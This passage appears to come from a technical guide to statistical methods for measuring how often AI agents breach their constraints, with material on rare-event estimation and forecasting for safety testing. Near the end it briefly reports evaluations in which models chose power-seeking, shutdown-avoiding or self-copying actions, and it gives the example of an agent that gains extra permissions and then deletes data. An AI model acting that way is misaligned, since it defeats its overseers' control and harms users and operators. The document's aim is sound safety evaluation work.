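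### More scenarios or more seeds

For a fixed number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues show that it is best to use as many scenarios as possible. The variance of the leak rate has a part that shrinks only with the number of scenarios and a part that shrinks with the total number of runs. Spreading the same runs over more scenarios reduces the first and leaves the second alone. With a leak rate of 3 percent and ρ at 0.3, the margins are:

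| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±2.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±5.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±1.9 |

Running the same 100 scenarios ten times as often barely reduces the margin of error. Even an unlimited number of seeds would leave a margin of 1.8 points, because the test would still cover only 100 of the situations the agent might meet.

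However, writing a good scenario often takes much more resources than running it. If a new scenario takes c times the resources of a run, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). When c is 20, that is about seven runs if ρ is 0.3 and about two if ρ is 0.8.

More seeds are also the right choice when only the tested scenarios matter. If the refund shop wants the average rate for just its four queues, the only source of error is variation between seeds, and the 8 percent figure has a margin of about 5 points. If the queues stand in for every queue that customers might create, ρ is about 0.13 and the design effect for 25 runs per queue is about 4, so the margin is about 11 points. Even that margin is optimistic, because four scenarios are too few to estimate how much scenarios differ. Repeated runs are also needed to tell whether a particular scenario goes wrong always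 or only occasionally.

Counting scenarios can mislead too, because test writers often produce many from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99 to 51 percent. A leak test with 100 scenarios made by changing the names and amounts in ten stories could have the same problem.

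This is hard to correct using the test data alone. Qiu tried a standard remedy, recomputing the score many times from randomly chosen templates, but with only ten templates the resulting intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time. Estimating ρ beforehand from other problems and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect gave intervals that contained the true score 93 to 98 percent of the time for concentrated sets. This worked for average success but not for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, for which coverage fell as low as 76 percent. A leak test that counts a scenario as failed after any breach in 16 runs uses the same form of statistic, so its intervals would need separate checking.

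### One run at temperature zero

Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero and run each scenario once to try to remove noise. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the agent at that temperature, because the setting changes the quantity being measured. Suppose an agent facing a large refund has an 8 percent chance of choosing the word that leads to approval. At temperature zero, it always chooses the more likely word, so its breach rate is zero. If the chance were 60 percent, the breach rate would be 100 percent. The test can therefore miss breaches that are unlikely in every scenario but would turn up in a large deployment.

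Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't necessarily make the average more precise. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. At temperature zero, each chance is rounded to 0 or 100 percent. The seed no longer matters, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the questions can't reduce it.

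Experiments show that temperature can shift a rate, though not always in the same direction. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent each risky prompt in a set to a chat model 100 times per setting. Safety failures rose from about 5.5 percent at temperature zero to 7.6 percent at 1.0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small chat models on 876 harmful requests and found that full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran solved 31.4 percent of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4 percent at zero. Another scored about the same at 0.2 as at zero, but that is a much smaller change in temperature. It is safest to test at the temperature the agent will use in practice.

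A single run also can't show the effect of the seed. In Larsen's experiment, 5 to 12 percent of requests, depending on the model, got different verdicts across five seeds even at temperature zero. At temperature 1.0, 13 to 24 percent did. Inconsistent grading caused some of these differences.

Larsen suggests that one sample per request is enough at temperature zero and three at low temperatures. That standard is based on how often a few samples give the same verdict as many, which is different from measuring a rate. A model that complies with a request 10 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of refusing three times in a row. The resulting verdict, "refuses", matches the model's usual behaviour but leaves out the 10 percent of runs in which it complies.

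Broadwater's plan for comparing models takes 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero but only 20 at 0.8, on the reasoning that failures show up sooner when outputs vary more. For estimating a rate, the plan should take more samples at 0.8 than at zero, because repeats at temperature zero are the most alike and so the least informative.

### Comparing two agents

Developers often want to know whether a new version breaches its constraints less often than the old one. Two versions tested on the same scenarios tend to fail on the same ones, so comparing them scenario by scenario removes the variation caused by some scenarios being harder than others. If the two versions' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

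McNemar's test does this for one run per scenario. Suppose each version runs once on 500 scenarios, and the old one breaches in 20 and the new one in 10. Both breach in eight of the same scenarios, so the old version alone breaches in 12 and the new version alone in two. Only these 14 disagreements are evidence of which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3 percent of the time. An unpaired comparison of 20 in 500 with 10 in 500 gives a probability of about 6 percent, which most researchers would not call significant.

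McNemar's test does not account for repeated runs of a scenario. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which tests agents that fix software bugs, notes that the test treats each recorded outcome as fixed and does not show how much a repeat would differ. The paper adds repeated runs to measure this variation. It also applies a Bonferroni correction to its ten comparisons, which requires stronger evidence for each because running more tests increases the chance of a false alarm. A leak report that compares agents at several grades of severity needs a similar correction.

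With several runs per scenario, a tester can use the bootstrap, which simulates repeating the test. A program draws 100 scenarios at random from the 100 tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all runs by both agents for each scenario drawn. It computes the difference in leak rates between the agents, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Drawing whole scenarios, rather than single runs, preserves the similarity between runs of the same scenario. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses both this method and McNemar's test on 97 workplace scenarios. The bootstrap doesn't help when there are no breaches, because every redrawn sample then has none either.

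Small leak rates require large comparisons. To have an 80 percent chance (the power of the test) of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each agent needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. For rates of 1 and 2 percent, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001. The answer is about 2,300 runs per agent. Telling 5 from 10 percent takes about 430, and telling 0.1 from 0.2 percent takes about 23,500. In each case one agent is twice as bad as the other, but the rarer the breaches, the more runs it takes to see enough of them.

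More runs are needed when runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between them for both agents, an unpaired comparison of breach rates of 1 and 2 percent needs about 8,600 runs per agent, 3.7 times as many as if the runs were independent. Testing both agents on the same scenarios can reduce this number. In the best case, the worse agent commits a breach in every scenario where the better one does, and about 780 scenarios, run once per agent, are enough. The agents' results then differ in about eight scenarios. McNemar's test needs at least six such differences to reach significance, even when they all go in the same direction.

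Bhardwaj puts the price of a complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15, so running each of two agents 2,300 times would cost $23,000 to $69,000. A developer who runs each of two versions 100 times usually can't tell whether a drop in the breach rate from 2 percent to 1 percent is real.

### What zero breaches show

A clean test is compatible with any true rate low enough that a run of luck could explain the result. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance is just 5 percent:

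(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10 runs without a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as 26 percent by the exact formula. After 60 such runs it could be as high as 4.9 percent, and after 300, 1 percent. Showing that harmful breaches stay within the refund shop's proposed limit of 0.1 percent would take 2,995 runs without one, and a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million. Few testers can do that many runs, so researchers have developed sampling methods for very rare events.

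The 3/n bound is a one-sided upper limit at 95 percent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early trials of medical treatments, recommends the general formula because it allows other confidence levels. At 99 percent, the bound is about 4.6/n. For zero breaches, the two-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n, because it allots half of its 5 percent error allowance to the lower limit, which is zero here and cannot be wrong. A report should state which kind of bound it uses.

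Drug trials face the same problem, because they may have too few patients to reveal a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule of three entered the medical literature in 1975, and that drug regulators now expect companies to use it for side effects that did not occur in trials. The paper also warns that if a side effect first comes to light after a drug is on sale, the bound from the trials can suggest that it is more common than it really is. Similarly, 4.9 percent is an upper bound on an agent's leak rate after 60 clean runs, not an estimate of the rate. The bound is lower for an agent with three breaches in 1,000 runs because it was tested more, which does not show that the first agent is more dangerous.

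*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A leak test needs the same questions, since a grader that misses breaches will also make runs look clean. The bound should also be based only on runs that offered an opportunity for a breach. Of the refund shop's 100 runs, 75 had a request above $200 and so offered one. If all 100 runs had been clean, those 75 would give a bound of 3.9 percent for queues that contain such a request, compared with 3.0 percent if all 100 were counted.

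The upper bound on the breach rate also depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With zero breaches in 100 scenarios run ten times each, the bound is 0.3 percent if the runs are independent and 3.0 percent if every run of a scenario has the same outcome. A test with no breaches gives no information about ρ, so the data cannot show where between those figures the right bound lies. A tester who claims 0.3 percent is therefore assuming that scenarios hardly differ in how likely they are to produce a breach. Counting each scenario once gives 3.0 percent, which is valid for any ρ, provided that the scenarios are independent draws from the situations of interest.

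The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 40 of 1,000 clean runs involved payments, the bound is 0.3 percent for all runs but 7.2 percent for payment runs.

### Adding prior information

A clean test can also be analyzed with Bayesian statistics. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each leak rate is before the test, and updates it with the results of the runs. A beta distribution is a convenient prior for rates. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*), then after *x* breaches in *n* runs the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), so the prior has the same effect as *a* earlier breaches and *b* earlier clean runs. The updated distribution gives a 95 percent credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95 percent probability if the prior is right. A confidence interval from a single test can't be interpreted this way.

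Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After 60 clean runs, the average of the updated distribution is 1/62, or 1.6 percent, and the 95 percent upper bound is 4.8 percent, almost the same as without a prior. The uniform prior is still an assumption, and an odd one for an agent trained to follow rules, because it gives a leak rate above 50 percent the same chance as one below 50 percent, and a rate below 1 percent only a 1 percent chance. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent, and this change alone lowers the bound after 60 clean runs to 3.1 percent.

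Real prior information can lower the bound much further. Suppose the previous version of an agent breached in 2 of 400 runs. If a tester updates a uniform prior with those runs and then with 60 clean runs of the new version, the upper bound is 1.4 percent, compared with 4.8 percent from the 60 runs alone. But this assumes that the new version breaches at the same rate as the old one, which is what the test was supposed to check. Bowyer and colleagues note that such priors tighten the interval but depend on information that is usually missing or unreliable. With few runs, a report should also give the bound under the uniform prior, so that readers can see how much reassurance the new test provides on its own.

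Bayesian models are more clearly useful when breach rates differ between scenarios. Bowyer and colleagues give each cluster of questions its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose average and spread the model also estimates. In their simulations with few clusters, only this method produced intervals that contained the true score at the stated rate. The corresponding model for leaks would give each scenario its own breach rate. Its prior on the spread of those rates is in effect a prior on ρ, so when there are no breaches, the result still depends heavily on that prior.

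### Stopping when the results look good

All the intervals so far assume that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. If the results affect when testing stops, the stated confidence is wrong. Suppose an agent has a true leak rate of 5 percent. A single batch of 60 runs has only a 4.6 percent chance of showing no breaches. But suppose a developer changes a few words in the prompt after each failed batch and publishes the first clean one. Even if the changes do nothing, the developer has a 38 percent chance of getting a clean batch within ten tries. The published upper bound of 4.9 percent would be below the true rate, and readers would not know about the failed batches.

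Checking a comparison repeatedly as the data come in has a similar effect. If two agents are equally good, a single test at the 5 percent level will show a false difference 5 percent of the time. If the tester checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14 percent. With ten checks, it is about 19 percent.

Stopping at the first breach biases the estimated rate upward. If the true rate is 2 percent, a tester who stops there and reports one divided by the number of runs will report 8 percent on average, because a breach in the first few runs gives a very high figure. Planning to stop at the tenth breach is much better. If that takes N runs, 9/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate.

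In a Bayesian analysis, the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping does not change it as long as the tester reports all the data. Some Bayesians therefore say their method is immune to the choice of when to stop. But the method does not limit how often a tester who stops at a favourable moment will approve an unsafe agent, and a buyer who relies on many such reports will care about that frequency.

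The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance, publish the plan and report every batch. Sequential tests need fewer runs on average, because the tester can check the results after each run and the error rate accounts for the repeated checks. Bhardwaj adapts the best-known sequential test, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to agents. The tester chooses an acceptable breach rate and an unacceptable one, say 1 and 5 percent, and the tolerated risk of each kind of wrong verdict, say 5 percent. A score starts at zero and changes after each run by the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that outcome at a 5 percent breach rate divided by its probability at 1 percent. A breach therefore adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61, and a clean run subtracts 0.041. The agent fails if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and passes if it falls to −2.94.

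In the sequential test, an agent with no breaches passes after 72 runs, and each breach adds about 39 runs. An agent fails if it has three breaches in the first 48 runs. A fixed test with the same error risks needs 181 runs and passes an agent with up to four breaches. The sequential test takes about 110 runs on average if the true breach rate is 1 percent, and fewer if it is 5 percent. Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78 percent in experiments with five models, but elsewhere in the same paper expects about half.

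This method requires the tester to choose both rates before starting, and an agent whose true rate lies between them may get either verdict. Runs must still be independent, so the tester should draw a new scenario for each run where possible. If the tester runs one scenario twenty times before moving to the next, that scenario alone could decide the verdict. The measured rate when testing stops is also biased, so a tester who wants a leak rate as well as a verdict needs either an estimation method that accounts for the stopping rule or a separate set of runs of fixed size. If the budget runs out before the score reaches either limit, the result is inconclusive and the agent has not passed.

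## Estimating breaches too rare to sample directly

If an agent does a million runs a day and breaches a constraint in one run in a million, it will commit about one breach a day. A developer who tests the agent 10,000 times before release has a 99 percent chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the breach rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a breach. Measuring a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10 percent of its value takes about 100 million runs, enough to observe about 100 breaches. At $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's range for complex tasks, those 100 million runs would cost $500 million.

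Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an early version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words, to models with one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely output. They ran about 4 billion inputs to find tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Some methods searched for inputs that produced the token, and others extrapolated from the model's internal activations. Both kinds beat plain sampling, and the search methods generally did better than extrapolation.

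Much of the later work fixes the input and estimates how often a randomly sampled output from the model is harmful, which is closer to the leak rate of a single scenario.

### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling makes breaches common and then corrects for having done so. The tester alters the model so that it misbehaves more often, draws outputs from the altered version and grades them. Each breach then counts not as 1 but as a weight, which is the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of samples:

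p̂ = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the i-th output, h is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the output's probabilities under the original and altered models. Each probability is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens in the output. The estimate is right on average because an output that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original does counts for a thousandth as much. This holds only if the altered model could produce every breach that the original could.

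Suppose the refund agent approves a certain $300 request with probability 0.0001, and an altered version approves it with probability 0.2. In 500 runs, the altered version approves it about 100 times. If there is only one way to word the approval, each breach has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. In 500 runs of the original agent, the tester would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no breach.

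The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the alteration favours the wrong breaches. Suppose the original agent approves the request immediately with probability 0.00002 and after looking up the order with probability 0.00008. For the altered agent, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.0004. In 82 percent of tests with 500 runs, the altered agent never approves the request after a lookup, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. If it does so once, that approval's weight of 0.2 raises the estimate to about 0.0004, four times the true rate. The average over many tests is still correct, but a tester who runs only one will probably get an estimate that is far too low. Ideally, the alteration would make every kind of breach more likely by the same factor.

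Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why one answer per question is not enough. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round refusals, and drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1.0. For comparison, they took a single reply at temperature zero.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
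|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends on the number of runs, as does any share of scenarios with a breach, and it is also very sensitive to grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would make 63 percent of requests appear to have a harmful reply. The table is good evidence that checking a single reply per request misses a lot of harmful behavior, but not that Llama-3.1-8B is unsafe on 74 percent of requests in ordinary use.

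Angell and colleagues then built altered versions of the models by adjusting their internal activations so that they refused less often. To keep an altered version close to the original, they could also blend the two models' token probabilities and switch to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings for these changes with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests. Estimates from 1,000 samples of the altered models mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples of the originals, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. It also worked for estimating how often models responded to harmless questions with flattery or made-up facts.

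Little evidence confirms these estimates for rates below about one in 10,000. At that rate, a set of 10,000 original replies contains one harmful reply on average, and the comparison left out requests whose set contained none. One published estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, and only the estimation method supports it.

Small changes in wording matter more than this imprecision. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful replies from about 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000. Even an exact rate for one scenario can therefore poorly predict the rate for a similar one.

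### Training the altered model

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model by further training, which can change its behaviour more flexibly than a fixed adjustment to its activations. Because very rare breaches provide almost no examples to train on, the training rewards a substitute that the tester can measure on every run, such as the probability the model gives to a certain word. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original and grows when the weights used in the estimate become too uneven.

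A good substitute rewards every way in which the breach can happen. If it leaves out a kind of breach, the estimate can be far too low, as in the lookup example, whereas rewarding some harmless runs too just wastes samples. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. Here, a substitute could reward any delete command, even one from an agent without the extra permissions.

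Their experiments used much simpler events, mainly the appearance of a given token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. The models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For GPT-2 and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, plain sampling needed over 800 times as much computing as the method, including the method's training. After training, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95 percent of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth. Estimates this imprecise would still distinguish one breach a day from one every few years.

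The training saves compute only when the event is rare. When the event was three given words in a fixed order, the method used more compute than plain sampling at a probability of one in 10,000, slightly less at 3 in 100,000, and about 1/35 as much at one in a million. In all three comparisons, 95 percent of estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the true probability.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a method from statistical physics. They take an existing text, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and then accept or reject the change using a rule that favours texts with the unusual property under study. They do this with several strengths of preference and pool the reweighted results, a technique called umbrella sampling. They applied it to hard-to-read stories from a model with 8 million parameters.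 When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own token events, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000. It is probably hard to reach a text that has nothing in common with the current one through gradual edits.

### Splitting a rare breach into stages

Multilevel splitting leaves the model as it is and divides the path to a breach into stages. If one run in ten contains an attempt, one attempt in ten succeeds, and the agent uses the result of one success in ten, then the probability of the worst outcome is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. In general,

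P(G ≥ 3) = P(G ≥ 1) × P(G ≥ 2 given G ≥ 1) × P(G ≥ 3 given G ≥ 2).

To estimate this rate, a tester does 1,000 runs and saves the state (the conversation and environment) when the agent makes an attempt, which happens in about 100 runs. The tester restarts each saved state ten times with new seeds, and about 100 of these 1,000 continuations succeed. The last stage starts from those successes. If the continuations were independent, the standard error would be about 16 percent of the rate. With 3,000 ordinary complete runs, it would be about 58 percent, because only about three would get through the last stage.

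Severity grades make convenient stages when a run must pass through each grade to reach the next. The refund shop's grades meet this condition. Attempts occurred in 8 percent of runs, five-eighths of those runs contained a completed breach, and three-fifths of the runs with a completed breach lost money, so 3 percent of all runs lost money. Owiredu-Ashley's scale, described earlier, doesn't meet the condition because an agent can expand someone's privileges (level 5) without first causing an irreversible effect (level 3).

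Continuations of the same saved state resemble each other, so the design effect applies here too. If even attempts occur in only one run in a million, the tester will have no states to save. The tester then has to add stages before those based on severity grades, which requires a measure of how close a run is to a breach.

Weighted ensemble sampling copies the runs that look most likely to lead to a breach and thins out the rest. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them partway. Two look like they might lead to a breach. The tester replaces those two with 50 copies that split their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. The tester also keeps a random 50 of the other 98 runs and splits the remaining weight of 0.98 among them. All 100 then continue with new random seeds. If five of the copies end in a breach and no other run does,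 the estimated breach probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The tester can pause and repeat the copying and thinning several times. The estimate is right on average however the tester groups the runs, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied this to partly written replies. In one test, a small model gave a children's story a toxic ending about 12 times in a million. The best groupings, which used the model's internal activations early in the text and a toxicity score later, were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because the first few words rarely reveal where a story is going. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

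Liu and colleagues also compared their weighted ensemble with the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues on harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Averaged over five repeats, the ensemble's estimates were off by 14, 16 and 26 percent for three types of request, and the importance sampling estimates by 31, 44 and 129 percent. But the true rates were 2.6, 3.8 and 0.25 percent, so plain sampling with the same budget of 1,024 replies would find about 27 and 39 harmful replies for the first two types. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well either method estimates breaches that occur once in a million replies.

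After estimating how often stories scored at least 5 for toxicity, Liu and colleagues reused the same samples to estimate how often they scored at least 3, a looser definition of a breach. The weighted ensembles that used internal activations were off by about 1 to 2 percent. Two methods that had altered the model to produce scores of 5 were off by about 60 percent, because a model altered to produce the worst breaches rarely produces milder ones. A tester who uses importance sampling may therefore need a separate altered model for each severity grade.

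### Scoring an estimate that is close to zero

Ordinary measures of error can mislead researchers who are comparing these methods. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. One method estimates three in a million, and another finds no breach and estimates zero. With rates expressed in millionths, the first method has a squared error of 4 and the second has a squared error of only 1, even though the second method's answer is useless.

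Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the ratio of the true rate to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. But it is infinite for an estimate of zero. They avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true rates, which is impossible when the true rates are unknown.

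Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

B = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

A small ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With α near 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's loss.

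Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's small models and tokens to test a form of multilevel splitting that works on a model's internal activations. Which method performed best depended on α. When α penalized overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, the new method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and tied on the third. When α penalized underestimates more heavily, the earlier method did better because it tended to overestimate. Neither result is more correct, since the right penalty depends on how the estimate will be used. A company deciding whether to release an agent that can move money may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but one comparing two versions of an agent needs estimates with little bias.

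Yang and colleagues count the orders of magnitude between the estimate and the true rate, treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong, and report the error that 95 percent of estimates stay within. A few enormous overestimates can dominate an average of squared relative error. This score avoids that problem, but it ignores how large the worst 5 percent of errors are. All these scores require a known true rate, so testers can use them only on events common or simple enough to check. They then have to assume that a method that works on those events also works on the breaches of interest.

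### Forecasting the worst scenarios

The methods described so far mostly estimate the breach rate for one fixed input. A deployed agent also receives inputs that nobody tested, and a few of them can produce nearly all the breaches. Suppose one input in 10,000 has a breach rate of 10 percent and every other input has a rate of one in 10 million. The overall rate is about one in 100,000, and the high-risk inputs account for 99 percent of it. A tester who measured 100 ordinary inputs perfectly would report a rate about 100 times too low.

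Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, offers a way to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores follow a straight line,

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries with a higher score. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. In an invented example, the worst of 10 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 100 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 1,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 10,000.

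Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for help with dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for such requests, the figure was 72 percent. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass. But a model can word the same harmful information in many ways, and measuring the total probability of all those wordings takes repeated sampling.

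In another experiment, closer to agent use, Jones and colleagues gave a model different system prompts and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which sought power, avoided shutdown or copied the model elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no tested prompt had pushed that probability above 0.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Choosing an action in a questionnaire is also much easier than carrying it out.

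The extrapolation assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which is often untrue once agents are in use. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. If all ten come from ordinary refund requests, they contain no information about a rare type of customer who makes the agent behave very differently. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so extrapolating from 1,000 scenarios to a billion runs, a span of six orders of magnitude, would go well beyond their evidence.

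Angell and colleagues also report successful predictions for unseen queries. They used a random 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70 percent. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and both groups contained rewordings of the same original requests, so this test was much easier than forecasting new situations.

### Clean records from the steps of a long task

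Some harmful tasks are so long that no test run completes one. Testers instead start the agent from prepared states partway through and check whether it can complete each step. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that how to interpret failure on every attempt depends on whether a failed attempt destroys the agent's earlier progress.

One reanalysis uses a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten times at every step of a four-step task. If an agent's success rate at every step were above 8.8 percent, forty failures in a row would have less than a 2.5 percent chance. At a rate of 8.8 percent, four successes in a row have a probability of about 6 in 100,000. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a limit of 1 percent on its chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps.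 A more exact calculation raises the number of attempts to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the 1 percent limit for only ten attempts.

If an agent must complete k steps, each with a small success rate p, its chance of finishing within B attempts is about Bpᵏ if failures erase all progress and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if they erase none. With four steps, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. An agent that saves files and notes between sessions is closer to the second case, so finding no breaches in short, fresh runs is much weaker evidence that breaches are rare than it seems.

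These results hold only if the agent succeeds at least as often in the prepared states as in the states it reaches by itself, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the test does not check it. It can fail when the steps share a hidden common cause. Suppose the agent can complete every step in the 1 percent of deployments where it has access to a certain document, and none otherwise. Tests of the individual steps would show a success rate of 1 percent each, and multiplying the rates for four steps would give one in 100 million, but the true chance of finishing would be 1 percent. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its failures, and an agent with a shortcut to the goal can skip the tested steps.

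### What changes with agents

Most of this evidence concerns single replies, and importance sampling is especially difficult for long runs. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. Suppose the probabilities that the original and altered models give each token typically differ by 5 percent, in either direction and independently. With outputs of 50 tokens, 1,000 samples would be equivalent to about 880 equally weighted ones. With 500 tokens they would be equivalent to about 290, and with 2,000 tokens, a length agents often far exceed in a run, to about seven.

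A tester can reduce the problem by altering the model only where a breach is likely to begin. For the refund agent, the tester could run the original model until a request above $200 arrives, use the altered version for the next decision, and then switch back. Tokens written by the original model have a ratio of 1, so they add nothing to the spread of the weights. But this misses breaches that depend on an earlier decision, unless the tester uses the altered version for that decision too.

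The formula can be used even when the environment is random. In the extension that Angell and colleagues outline for conversations, each user message has the same probability whichever model is running, given the conversation so far. Those probabilities cancel, so only the model's own tokens affect the weight. The same applies to tool results and web pages. They still add noise, though, and altering the model does not make rare events in the environment more common. If the refund agent breaches its limit only when the payments system times out at a particular moment, the tester also has to make such timeouts more frequent and include their probabilities in the weights.

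Importance sampling requires a way to alter the model and the probability of every token, including any hidden reasoning, under both the original and altered models. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside testers of closed models usually don't. Splitting and weighted ensembles can work without it because they only require restarting a saved run and scoring its progress. Scoring is the harder of the two because an event such as deleting the customer database either happens or doesn't, and an agent one command away from doing it may look no different from one that never would.

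Restarting an agent also means restoring everything it has changed. A tester can copy a simulated payments system and a simulated customer, but can't undo changes to a real website or unsend an email. For the refund shop, the most practical first step would be to save runs just before the agent decides on a large refund and restart them many times. The shop could test this method on runs that lose money, which at 3 percent are common enough for ordinary sampling to check the estimate, before relying on it for breaches that nobody has yet seen.

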